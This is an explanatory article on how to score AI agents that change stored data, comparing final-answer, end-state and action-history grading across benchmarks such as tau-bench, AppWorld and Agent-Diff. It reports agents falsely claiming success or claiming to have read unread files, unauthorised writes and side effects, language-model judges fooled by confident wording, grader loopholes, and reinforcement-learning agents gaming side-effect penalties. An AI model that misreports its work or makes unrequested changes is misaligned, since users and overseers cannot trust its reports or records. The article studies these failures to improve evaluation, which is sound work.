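# Evaluating AI agents that change stored data: final answers, end states and action histories

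## What changes when an agent can write to a system

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model (a system that produces text) chooses and carries out actions in other software, such as searching a shop's order records, sending an e-mail or moving money. Developers test agents before releasing them to customers, and usually score them by the share of tasks they complete. What the score means depends on what the tester checked. Checking the answer is natural when an agent only answers questions, but an agent that cancels bookings or edits files also changes stored data. Critics say that scoring only the answer makes such agents look more competent than they are.

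### Tools and test environments

A language model on its own can only produce text. To let it act, a developer gives it tools, which are functions that a program outside the model can run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes a tool for returning goods that takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method. To use it, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and those values. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model then either calls another tool or writes to the customer, and this repeats until the conversation ends.

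An agent's *final answer* is the last message or value it gives, including any claim that the task is done. Its *action history* is the ordered record of everything it read, wrote and said during the run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" for much the same record. The guide also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the surrounding program together.

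An unproven agent could make mistakes in real customers' orders, so testers build a test environment, a working imitation of the system. The shop in *τ-bench* has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, all fictitious. The agent gets fifteen tools, seven of which write to the database, and a policy document with the shop's rules. A second language model plays the customer. The code enforces some of the rules, so a call with a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error. The agent must follow others without that check. In the airline half of the test, the policy sets how many free bags each class of passenger gets, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

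A test environment must also be reset between runs. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides four working websites (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system) and scripts that return them to a fixed initial state. Without the reset, an agent that deletes a product review changes the task for the next agent. A reading test doesn't need a reset because reading the text doesn't change it.

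### Reading and writing

Two WebArena tasks show the difference between reading data and changing it. One asks when the customer last bought shampoo. The agent looks through the purchase history and reports a date, leaving the shop unchanged. The other asks the agent to delete the reviews written by a particular scammer. If the agent does so, the reviews remain deleted after the conversation closes. *Persistent state* is data that outlasts the agent's run, such as database rows, files, bookings, payments and permissions. The *end state* is the contents of the recorded system when the run stops.

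Zhou and colleagues score information-seeking tasks by comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer. They score tasks that change stored data by running a program that inspects the site's database or pages. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), a later paper on web agents, states the same split as a formula. Success on an information-seeking task is Match(*â*, *a\**), where *â* is the agent's answer and *a\** is the reference. Success on a task that changes data is Validate(*s_T*), which depends on the final state of the environment, *s_T*, and not on the agent's answer.

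Many tasks require the agent both to change stored data and to report information. In one *τ-bench* task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can't do both, she'll choose whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each option would save. The agent must make one database change and give her two figures.

The distinction between reading and writing predates agents. On the web, a request counts as "safe" if it asks for no change to the server. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, notes that the server may still log the request or update its statistics. The label therefore describes what the caller asked for and doesn't guarantee that all stored data stays the same.

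The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the predominant open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive or harmless to call twice. An unmarked tool is assumed to write data and possibly destroy it. But according to a post on the MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), all these marks are hints, and a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Testers therefore have to check the data to know whether a run changed anything. The wording of the task isn't enough to go on either, because an agent with write access can alter a record while looking up a date.

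*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available MCP tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Downloads are a proxy for use, because Stein could not observe whether anyone called a tool after downloading it. The figures also cover mostly programmers. Software development accounts for 90% of downloads, and most action tools do things like editing files. Payment tools are a small but fast-growing category.

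### Where final-answer scoring came from

The practice of scoring the answer comes from question answering, a branch of language research where the answer is all the system produces. *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Evaluation*, by Voorhees and Tice, describes the track as the first large-scale evaluation of systems that return answers rather than lists of documents. Human assessors judged the responses. Voorhees and Tice (2000) reported that assessors legitimately disagreed about correctness even for short factual questions, and argued that evaluations would have to accept this because the eventual users would disagree in the same way.

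A later test left less room for disagreement by restricting what could count as an answer. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer had to be a stretch of text in the passage. For example, a system asked what causes precipitation to fall should pick out the word "gravity". Rajpurkar and colleagues say an important benefit of this restriction is that answers are easier to evaluate. To allow for variation, they also collected at least two more human answers to each question in the development and test sets.

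A program can mark answers this short, usually by exact match. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), the program converts the system's answer and the human answers to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and gives a point if the result equals any of the human answers, so "The gravity." passes and "a force" fails. Exact match is also used to evaluate agents. *FlowSteer* (2026), which trains a model to design workflows for agents, uses it on four question-answering collections. Zhou and colleagues cite the question-answering literature when they adopt it for WebArena's information tasks, but they loosen it where the phrasing can vary. One rule accepts any answer that contains the reference text, and another uses a language model to judge whether answers such as "2h58min" and "2:58" mean the same thing.

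All of this assumes that the user needs only the answer and that the tester can write down the correct answer before the run begins. Both assumptions hold when someone asks why rain falls. They want only the answer, "gravity", which is correct whatever the system does. But whether "Your booking is cancelled" is true depends on what the agent did before saying it. Comparing that sentence with a reference text can show only that the agent said what was expected, not whether it cancelled the booking.

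### One task, five runs

Later sections return to the following invented example. A customer of a travel company has two hotel bookings, one in March and one in April. She asks the company's agent to cancel the March booking and refund her 120 dollars. Company policy requires the agent to check her identity before it changes anything, but no code enforces this. The check is a lookup that leaves no trace in the booking database. The system e-mails the hotel whenever a booking is cancelled.

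The agent attempts the task five times from the same starting point. All five runs end with the same message to the customer: the March booking is cancelled and 120 dollars are on their way.

| Run | What the agent does | How things stand afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Checks her identity, cancels the March booking, issues the refund | March cancelled, April in place, 120 dollars refunded |
| B | Checks her identity, looks up both bookings, writes nothing | Both bookings in place, no refund |
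| C | Does everything in run A, and also overwrites the phone number in another customer's record | As after run A, except that the other customer's record is wrong |
| D | Checks her identity, cancels the April booking by mistake, restores it, then cancels the March one and issues the refund | Database as after run A, but the April hotel has received a notice of cancellation |
| E | Cancels the March booking and issues the refund without checking who is asking | Database as after run A |

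### Terms for what went wrong

A tester who compares the database before and after a run gets a *state difference*, the list of records inserted, updated or deleted. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software such as Slack and Google Calendar, computes it from two snapshots. Records only in the later snapshot are inserts, records only in the earlier one are deletes, and records with the same primary key (identifying number) in both but different contents are updates. The list for run A has two entries, the changed status of the March booking and the new refund. The list for run C has the same two entries and a third.

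That third entry is a *side effect*, a change the agent caused that the task neither required nor allowed. Duplicate records and edits to unrelated objects are typical cases in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test built on business workflows. Some fields, mainly clock times, differ between any two runs, so *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) first drops them and then checks each remaining change against a list of what the task permits. Anything off the list counts as unauthorised. Whoever writes the task has to think of every legitimate change in advance, but nobody has to foresee the ways an agent might do damage. A related idea is the *invariant*, a condition that must hold whatever the agent does. For example, run C breaks the invariant "No other customer's record changes".

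Run B is a *false success*, meaning that the agent claims completion but the system shows that the task was not done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) counted such runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps. Agents in AppWorld record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, and a separate program checks what they changed. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had entered "success" in 1,425, or 76%. This figure excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. Still, when an agent fails and has to record a status, its report seems unreliable.

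A *corrupt success* is a run that an evaluator scores as a success even though the agent broke a rule along the way. Run E would be a corrupt success if an evaluator passed it.

An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can fully undo. Databases often have recovery functions, so a deleted row is not always lost for good. The main measure in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) therefore counts a loss as permanent only if the data are still missing or wrong after a recovery drill with the database's own tools. E-mail has no equivalent drill, and in run D the hotel still has the notice even though the agent restored the April booking. For this reason, *No Task Fails Every Time* places mail to outsiders in its highest class of severity, alongside deleted records.

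Evaluators make mistakes too. A *false pass* accepts a bad run and a *false fail* rejects a good one.

An agent may behave differently each time it tries the same task, so testers often repeat the task and report one of two figures. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues proposed for work such as customer service, is the chance that all *k* succeed. An agent that gets a task right 75% of the time has a *pass^3* of about 42%.

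There are three views of what a tester should score. On the final-answer view, a run succeeds if it gives the answer that a correct run would have given. On the end-state view, a run succeeds if the system contains all the required changes and no others when the run stops. The action-history view also requires the agent to have followed the rules at every step.

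## The case for scoring the final answer

Scoring the final answer makes sense when the answer is all the user wants. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) tests what language models know with short factual questions, such as how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. An automatic grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions the model attempted. Suppose a model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right. The shares are 60% and 75%, and the score is about 67%. If it had guessed at the other 20 and missed them all, both shares would be 60%, and so would the score. Scoring only final answers can therefore still penalize wrong guesses.

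The same method works for agents that have to look things up or calculate. Each question in *GAIA* (2023), a test for general AI assistants, has one correct answer: a few words, a number or a list. A program checks whether the agent's answer matches it almost exactly. *GAIA* calls this scoring "automated, fast, and factual".

Scoring the final answer also takes little setup, because the tester needs no copy of a database and no record of what the agent did. Testers can compare very different systems, since a person in a library and an agent with forty tools can answer the same questions and a program can mark both with the same key. The score also doesn't depend on the method used. GAIA's annotators noted which capabilities they had needed for each question, but an AI system that reaches the right answer another way loses no marks.

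Graders that look beyond the answer also make mistakes. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts read the complete records of 496 runs on four tests of tool use. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). In some of these, the official grader had failed an agent that had done the task, for instance because the stored data didn't match the expected data exactly. But Vaghasiya and colleagues also list answer-only scoring among the faults they found.

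### Five identical messages

In the travel-company example, all five runs end with the same message, so a grader that sees only this message must give them the same score. If the reference answer reports a cancellation and a refund of 120 dollars, all five runs pass and the agent scores 100%, even though it changed nothing in run B. A more careful reference answer or a better grader still couldn't distinguish the runs by their final messages.

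A defender can reply that runs like B should be rare. If agents that fail nearly always admit it, the final answer is a good guide to whether the agent did the task, and checking the database is unnecessary. Researchers have tested whether agents admit failure this reliably.

### How often failing agents claim success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani counted false successes. Most of the data come from *τ²-bench*, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built as a successor to *τ-bench*, keeping the shop and the airline and adding a telecom company's support desk. From the public leaderboard, Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The test's grader, which relies mainly on the end state, had passed 8,146 of the runs and failed 1,730.

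The grader's verdict doesn't show what the agent told the customer, so Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by their closing messages, using two lists of text patterns. The first list covered claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set". The second covered admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human agent". A run counted as a false success if its closing message matched only the first list, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. Human labels agreed with the patterns for 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs from the first two groups.

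False successes made up 45% of the failures on airline tasks, 47% on shop tasks and 3% on telecom tasks. (The paper's text gives 48% for the shop, but the counts match the 47% in its table.) The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking generates long reasoning before it replies, but Advani found that this reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked and no check of whether it had.

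The patterns match only wording. If an agent cancels an order against policy and accurately reports the cancellation, the run still counts as a false success. So not all of the 616 runs involve an agent reporting an action it never took. This doesn't affect the assessment of answer-only scoring, because a grader that relies on the message would pass the run either way.

The AppWorld rate, 75.8% of failures with a recorded status, doesn't depend on wording. Advani took it from two of the four agent designs, leaving out the two that record "success" whenever they finish. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all considerably older than those in the τ²-bench data. The figure is good evidence that the problem isn't an artefact of the text patterns, but it is a poor guide to how often current agents do this.

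Newer models still misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, then checked the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those runs it explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, and they warn against applying the rates to agent work in general.

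Those tasks involved reading and reporting, where the answer is supposed to be the whole product. But a review should also assure the user that nothing else is wrong. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. A tester can score the answer against the planted defects, but someone who asks for a real review has no such list and can't tell from the report which files the agent skipped.

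### How far the score overstates success

The percentages below, calculated from Advani's counts, show how much a tester would overstate success by believing the agent. They assume the tester accepts every real or false success and rejects the honest failures and ambiguous runs.

| Domain | Runs | Real successes | With false successes accepted | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 78.1% | 88.0% | about 10 points |
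| Retail | 4,029 | 77.8% | 88.3% | about 10.5 points |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 89.1% | 89.5% | under 1 point |
| All | 9,876 | 82.5% | 88.7% | about 6 points |

Overall, the 8,146 real successes give a success rate of 82.5%. Adding the 616 false ones raises it to 88.7%, and about one accepted run in fourteen would then be false. A tester who also accepted the 361 ambiguous runs would get 92.4%.

The overstatement is (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the real success rate and *f* is the share of failures in which the agent claims success, so it is largest for agents that fail often and seldom report it. In the AppWorld runs of the two designs that Advani kept, agents recorded "success" 2,014 times and "fail" 454 times. Since 1,425 of the recorded successes were false, only 589 were real. Among runs with a recorded status, the agents' own reports would give a success rate of 82%, but the real rate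 was 24%. Most of this 58-point gap comes from how often these older agents failed.

The dependence on *f* also weakens the argument that answer scores make systems comparable. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks, but one claims success in 13% of its failures and the other in 79%, the lowest and highest rates in the τ²-bench data. A tester who believed them would score the first at 82.6% and the second at 95.8%, giving the higher score to the agent that admits failure less often.

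Errors in the official verdicts can make the overstatement look larger than it is. Vaghasiya and colleagues included τ²-bench's retail tasks in their audit, and some of the runs that Advani counts as false successes may be correct runs that the grader wrongly failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) looks for the same problem in the airline half of the original τ-bench. One kind of fault is a customer request with several reasonable readings when the answer key accepts only one. The actual share of wrongly failed runs is unknown, but if a fifth of the 616 false successes were really correct, the overall overstatement would shrink from 6.2 points to 5.0.

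### Why language-model judges miss false success

Testers who can't inspect the database often use a *judge*, a second language model that reads the record of the run and assesses whether the agent completed the task. This method goes beyond scoring the final answer, because the judge's input usually includes the tool calls too. Advani tried five judge models on about 300 τ²-bench runs, with instructions that ranged from a plain question to a checklist and a turn-by-turn review.

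The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The highest score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani had removed the agent's closing message. The same model scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

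Confident language seems to have skewed the judges' scores. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored runs that ended with a confident message, such as the announcement of a refund, 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the real outcome. They also ranked failures that the agent admitted below failures that it reported as successes.

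In AppWorld, where the judges saw lists of software calls and no closing message, the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that the judges mistook long sequences of calls for finished work. But a score of 0.54 doesn't show that the judges failed, because the comparison set false successes against honest failures and contained no real successes. A perfect judge would reject every run with equal confidence and score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.274 with a checklist is stronger evidence of failure, because it means the model usually rated the false success as more likely to be complete than the honest failure.

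Advani trained much simpler classifiers that did better than the judges. They count words and pairs of words and learn which ones go with false success. On τ²-bench tasks that were absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85. If people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

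Unlike the judges, the classifiers had the advantage of learning from labelled runs of the same test. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, their AUROC fell below 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier's AUROC recovered to 0.83. Somebody has to produce those labels by checking what happened in the system, so a classifier can reduce the number of runs a company checks but can't eliminate the need for checking.

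Newer judges have done better on the same test. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the tool calls and the customer's goal and asked it to rate the service, putting policy and task resolution first. Its AUROC was 0.73. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. A second judge saw neither the tool calls nor the goal and rated how the conversation felt to the customer. Its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. The judges were also asked to rate different things, so the extra evidence may not explain the whole difference.

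People did no better when they rated satisfaction. In a study by Bodhwani and colleagues, three human raters scored 150 conversations. Of the conversations they found satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample, so their ratings gave no indication of whether the customer had got what she asked for.

A company that only wants to choose between agents might accept a biased score as long as the better agent comes out ahead. The judge with access to the tool calls ranked 25 agent configurations in nearly the same order as the official grader, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two configurations were within 10 percentage points of each other, which is when a company most needs a test, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time.

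### What the telecom result shows

Telecom agents failed too, but they rarely claimed success when they did. Advani suggests that independent verification may have limited false claims. Only the agent can use tools in the shop and airline tasks, but in telecom the simulated customer also has thirty tools for inspecting and changing the settings on her phone. In one task that Barres and colleagues describe, the phone has no service. The agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, and she reports that she still has no signal. The agent then has her take out the SIM card and put it back, which solves the problem. If the agent had said the phone was fixed after the first step, the customer could have seen that it wasn't.

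The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. Telecom is the only domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in other ways. Most of its tasks are repairs, and a failed repair is easy to notice. Its policy tells the agent to check that a bill's status is "paid" before telling the customer it is, and the retail policy has no such instruction. Its simulated customers were also more reliable. Barres and colleagues checked conversations by hand and found customer errors in 16% of telecom conversations, 40% of retail ones and 47% of airline ones. A customer who asks for the wrong thing can cause a run to fail even though the agent did what she asked and correctly reported it.

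Advani's text patterns may also explain part of the drop. They contain many words for refunds and bookings, and a message such as "your phone is working again" matches neither list. But only 18% of telecom failures were ambiguous, and counting all of them as false claims would raise the rate to just 21%, less than half the airline rate. The drop therefore looks real, but its cause is unknown. Advani also presents independent verification as a hypothesis to test in more settings.

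Asking agents for evidence may reduce false reports even without a second party. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks in which a required tool fails in a fixed way, so any claim of success lacks support. Agents made far fewer false reports, and still gave useful responses, under a policy that tied their claims to evidence. Nobody else checked the result during the run, so this doesn't settle the telecom question, but it suggests that the rate of false claims depends on the agent's instructions as well as the model.

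### Checking the answer against the system

The best reply from those who defend scoring the final answer is to count an answer as correct only if it is true. "Your booking is cancelled" should earn a point only if the booking is cancelled, so the tester has to check the stored data.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build or modify other agents, includes a check of this kind, comparing the coding agents' final reports with records of what they did and delivered. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output on two development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. In the tasks where agents built or improved another agent, nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with them. On this evidence,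 a tester with little time should check claims of success first.

To check whether the final answer is true, the tester has to read the stored data. *AgentSWE* notes that a log entry marking an operation as complete doesn't show that the files ended up as they should. But once the tester reads the database to check the answer, the database determines the score, which is the main point of the end-state view.

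Checking the agent's claims against the stored data can still miss errors. In the travel-company example, run B now fails because the March booking is still in place. Runs C, D and E pass as before because everything the agent told the customer is true. But in run C, the agent also overwrote another customer's phone number. The message doesn't mention this, so a tester who checks only the agent's claims won't find it.

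## The case for scoring the end state

A tester who compares the database before and after run C will find the overwritten phone number, whatever the agent told the customer. People who score the end state think this comparison should decide the result. When the agent stops, the customer either has her refund or doesn't, and the company's staff will work from the records as the agent left them. The agent deserves credit for leaving those records correct, by any method the company allows.

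There are usually several such routes. An agent might find the March booking by asking for its number or by searching for the customer's e-mail address, and it might issue the refund before or after cancelling. A grader that compares the tool calls with a reference sequence would wrongly fail some of these runs. *Agent-Diff* criticises sequence matching for this reason and adds that even a matching sequence doesn't guarantee the intended change. Yao and colleagues also had a practical reason for comparing databases. Conversations about the same request can vary widely, and judging them usually takes people, whose verdicts are slow and subjective. A program can compare two databases quickly and gives the same verdict every time.

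End-state scoring can also be stricter than a reader of the agent's work would be. In a case from *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a test of agents on everyday computer tasks, an agent wrote a good briefing on a company's competitors. It was also supposed to add events to Apple Calendar and a note to Apple Notes, but it wrote them to separate files, and the run didn't pass. All the right content existed, but a user who opened her calendar wouldn't have seen the events.

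### From two snapshots to a verdict

A snapshot is a copy of the stored data at one moment. In the travel-company example, scoring a run takes eight steps:

1. The tester restores the starting snapshot.
2. The agent works until it stops or runs out of time.
3. The tester takes a second snapshot.
4. A program compares the two snapshots to get the state difference.
5. The program discards fields that vary from run to run, such as the time of the last update.
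6. The program looks for the required changes. The March booking must have gone from "confirmed" to "cancelled", and there must be exactly one new refund, of 120 dollars, to this customer.
7. Any change still on the list counts as a side effect, unless the task allows it.
8. The program tests the invariants, such as "No other customer's record changes".

The invariants in the last step guard against mistakes in the list of required changes, which penalizing leftover changes can miss. Suppose the tester required one cancelled booking but forgot to specify which. An agent that cancelled a stranger's booking would meet the requirement and leave no other changes, so only the invariant would catch the error.

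If the tester checks only the March booking, runs A, C, D and E pass and run B fails. If the tester checks the full state difference, run C also fails because it overwrote the phone number. Runs A, D and E still pass because they leave the database in the same condition.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses two terms from software specification. The *postcondition* is that the requested change happened, and the *frame condition* is that nothing else changed. Specifying what should stay the same has been known in AI as the frame problem since McCarthy and Hayes described it in 1969. Testers can make it manageable by listing the permitted changes.

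The snapshot has to cover much more than the records the task mentions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses reports of agents harming users' files. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project the agent was working on, affecting system files, the user's other files or secrets such as passwords. This is a share of reported harm, so it doesn't show how often agents cause harm. One agent, trying to fix a missing header (a small file that a program needs), removed the entire set of tools for building software. A snapshot of the project folder would have missed this. Even a snapshot of the whole disk can miss a leaked password, because an agent can copy a password into a message without changing any file.

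### Why similarity scores mislead

Scoring the share of records that are correct at the end would be simpler, but it can hide serious errors. An agent that wrongly deletes one row, such as somebody's booking, from a 10,000-row database would still score 99.99%.

An agent that does nothing also scores well. Suppose the travel company's database starts with 10,000 rows. A correct run changes one row and adds another, so the correct end state has 10,001. Run B writes nothing, so 9,999 rows are correct and it scores 99.98%. Run C does the job but damages one record, and scores 99.99%. Run A scores 100%. If the company had ten times as many customers, the three scores would be closer together, even though the agent did the same work.

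Comparing only the changes leaves the untouched rows out of the calculation. Run B made neither of the two required changes. Run C made both, but it also made a third, unwanted change.

The tester still has to decide whether to give credit for a half-finished task. *ClawForge* (2026), a test of agents that work through a command line, includes tasks in which the agent must replace something wrong. In one, the agent has to retire an outdated to-do item for a product release, create the correct item and add a matching calendar event. Under strict scoring, an agent fails if it adds the new item but leaves the old one, or if it only removes the old one. No model reached 17% on tasks of this kind. With partial credit, models scored between 0.41 and 0.68 on repairing faulty data, although that category may not contain exactly the same tasks. Strict scoring seems right for this example, because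 a team with both items on its list may be worse off than before if nobody can tell which to follow.

### Three implementations

τ-bench compares the final database with a goal database. For each task, Yao's team wrote down the changes that a correct agent would make, and the result of those changes is the goal. In the water-bottle task, the only correct change is a return of one item to one credit card. The agent can look up anything it likes, but the final database must be "identical to the unique ground truth outcome database". Its messages must also contain the two amounts the customer asked for, 54.04 and 41.64. Each part scores 0 or 1, and the program multiplies them, so a run passes only if both are right.

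*Agent-Diff* describes τ-bench as checking only the target data and missing changes elsewhere. This conflicts with the description by Yao and colleagues, in which the final database must be identical to the goal. Under that rule, τ-bench would fail run C because of its unwanted extra change.

A goal database works badly when the agent should refuse, because the goal is then the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks this way.

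AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the goal database with hand-written tests. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models for such work, reports that AppWorld has nine imitation apps, 457 functions that the agent can call, and 101 database tables with 370,000 rows. In one of the 750 tasks, the user has paid for a work dinner and wants to send payment requests to the coworkers who still owe their share. According to Abrich, the tests for this task check which tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing requests, and they match each new request to the amount that its receiver owes. Tests like these can accept several end states because they constrain only what they check.

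The tests can also miss errors. Abrich took the correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks and repeated the last write in each. In the dinner task, this sent one coworker two requests for the same money. The run still passed because the tests matched requests by receiver and didn't count them. Six of the 48 edited runs changed extra data and still passed, three from versions of the dinner task and three from versions of a task that adds songs to a queue. When Abrich added a test that counted the new records, it rejected all six and passed the correct runs.

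Since Abrich made these edits by hand, they don't show how often agents cause such damage. But in 29 failed runs from AppWorld's own baselines, the agent made the same payment-request call twice. Abrich found a different gap in WorkArena, a test in which agents fill in business forms in a browser. Its checker reads the requested fields from the saved record but relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to other fields. Submitting the form loads a new page, and the script's warning can disappear with the old one. When the checker ran once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Comparing the whole saved record would have revealed the extra value.

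### Agent-Diff's design and results

*Agent-Diff*, published in February 2026, compares full snapshots. Its developers built working copies of four services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. The agent writes code that sends requests to what look like the real services, and the test redirects those requests to the copies. Every run gets its own copy of the data, so many runs can happen at once without affecting each other.

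The 224 tasks require 1 to 24 requests each, with an average of 5.3. In one Box task, the agent must find two copies of a text about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy, read the other and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. Two assertions describe the correct result, one requiring a deleted file and the other an updated file. Each assertion specifies the kind of change, the table, the conditions the fields must meet and the number of matching records. A required count would have rejected the duplicate payment requests in AppWorld.

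The program accepts a change only if it matches an assertion or affects only fields on the task's ignore list, such as update times. Any other change is a side effect, and the agent gets zero for the whole task. For example, an agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but also deletes an unrelated file scores 0 out of 10. The overall score is the number of assertions satisfied in runs without side effects, divided by the number of assertions in all tasks. The pass rate is stricter because it counts only runs that satisfied every assertion and had no side effects.

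Nine models attempted each task three times without any documentation for the services. DeepSeek V3.2 came first with a score of 88.1 and a pass rate of 76%, and Llama 4 Scout came last with 38.0 and 29%. The two measures sometimes rank models differently. Grok 4.1 Fast had a higher score than Gemini 3 Flash (74.9 against 73.8) but passed fewer tasks (52% against 67%). The pass rate is more useful to someone who needs finished work. All nine models are older or smaller than today's leading ones, so the results are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

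One pair of runs shows the method catching a false success. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to gather files into a Box "hub", a feature that Box had opened to outside programs only in July 2025. Without documentation, the model tried an unrelated feature, got empty responses and said it had finished. The run failed because the second snapshot contained no hub. Given the documentation, the same model created the hub, added the files, checked the hub's contents and passed.

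Neither measure shows how often agents cause side effects, because unfinished work also lowers both. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) separates side effects from unfinished work. It gave 11 models 201 tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets, and specified which writes the user had authorised in each task. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised write. Many of these were in deliberately ambiguous tasks. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" e-mail when there are two. If the agent writes anything before asking which e-mail the user means, that counts as a violation. In the 156 tasks without such ambiguity, the rate was 4.1%. Those tasks contained traps too, so the rate in ordinary office work may be lower.

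Checking only whether an agent achieved its goal would also hide large differences between models. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal about equally often, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs. But GPT-5.4 made unauthorised writes in 7.5% of its runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 23.9%.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* identifies writes from the action history and argues that a final-state measure would have counted runs with unauthorised writes as successes. This is true of a measure that checks only for the requested result. Comparing the full state before and after a run would also reveal an unauthorised write, provided that the snapshots cover the place where it happened and the agent didn't undo it.

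### What to compare the end state with

The list of changes depends on the baseline, the state the tester compares the end state with. Agent-Diff uses the starting state, while τ-bench uses the result of a reference solution. A third option is the state that would exist if the agent hadn't acted. This is the same as the starting state in an isolated test environment where only the agent changes data, but it can differ in a live system, where other people and automatic processes change data too.

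The choice came up earlier in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers there wanted agents to avoid side effects without having to list them all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

reward for the task − *β* × *d*(current state, baseline state)

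Here *d* measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and *β* sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The penalty should be large enough to stop the agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

Krakovna and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to do harm when its side effects are measured against a poor baseline. In one of their simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Once he has eaten it, nothing can restore the starting state, so an agent penalised for distance from that state learned to take the sushi off the belt. Something similar could happen at the travel company if a hotel lowers its April price while the agent is working. Compared with the starting snapshot, the new price looks like a side effect, and an agent trained on that score could learn to put the old price back.

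A no-agent baseline removes this problem, because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. In a second simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. Without the agent the vase would be broken, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent learned to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

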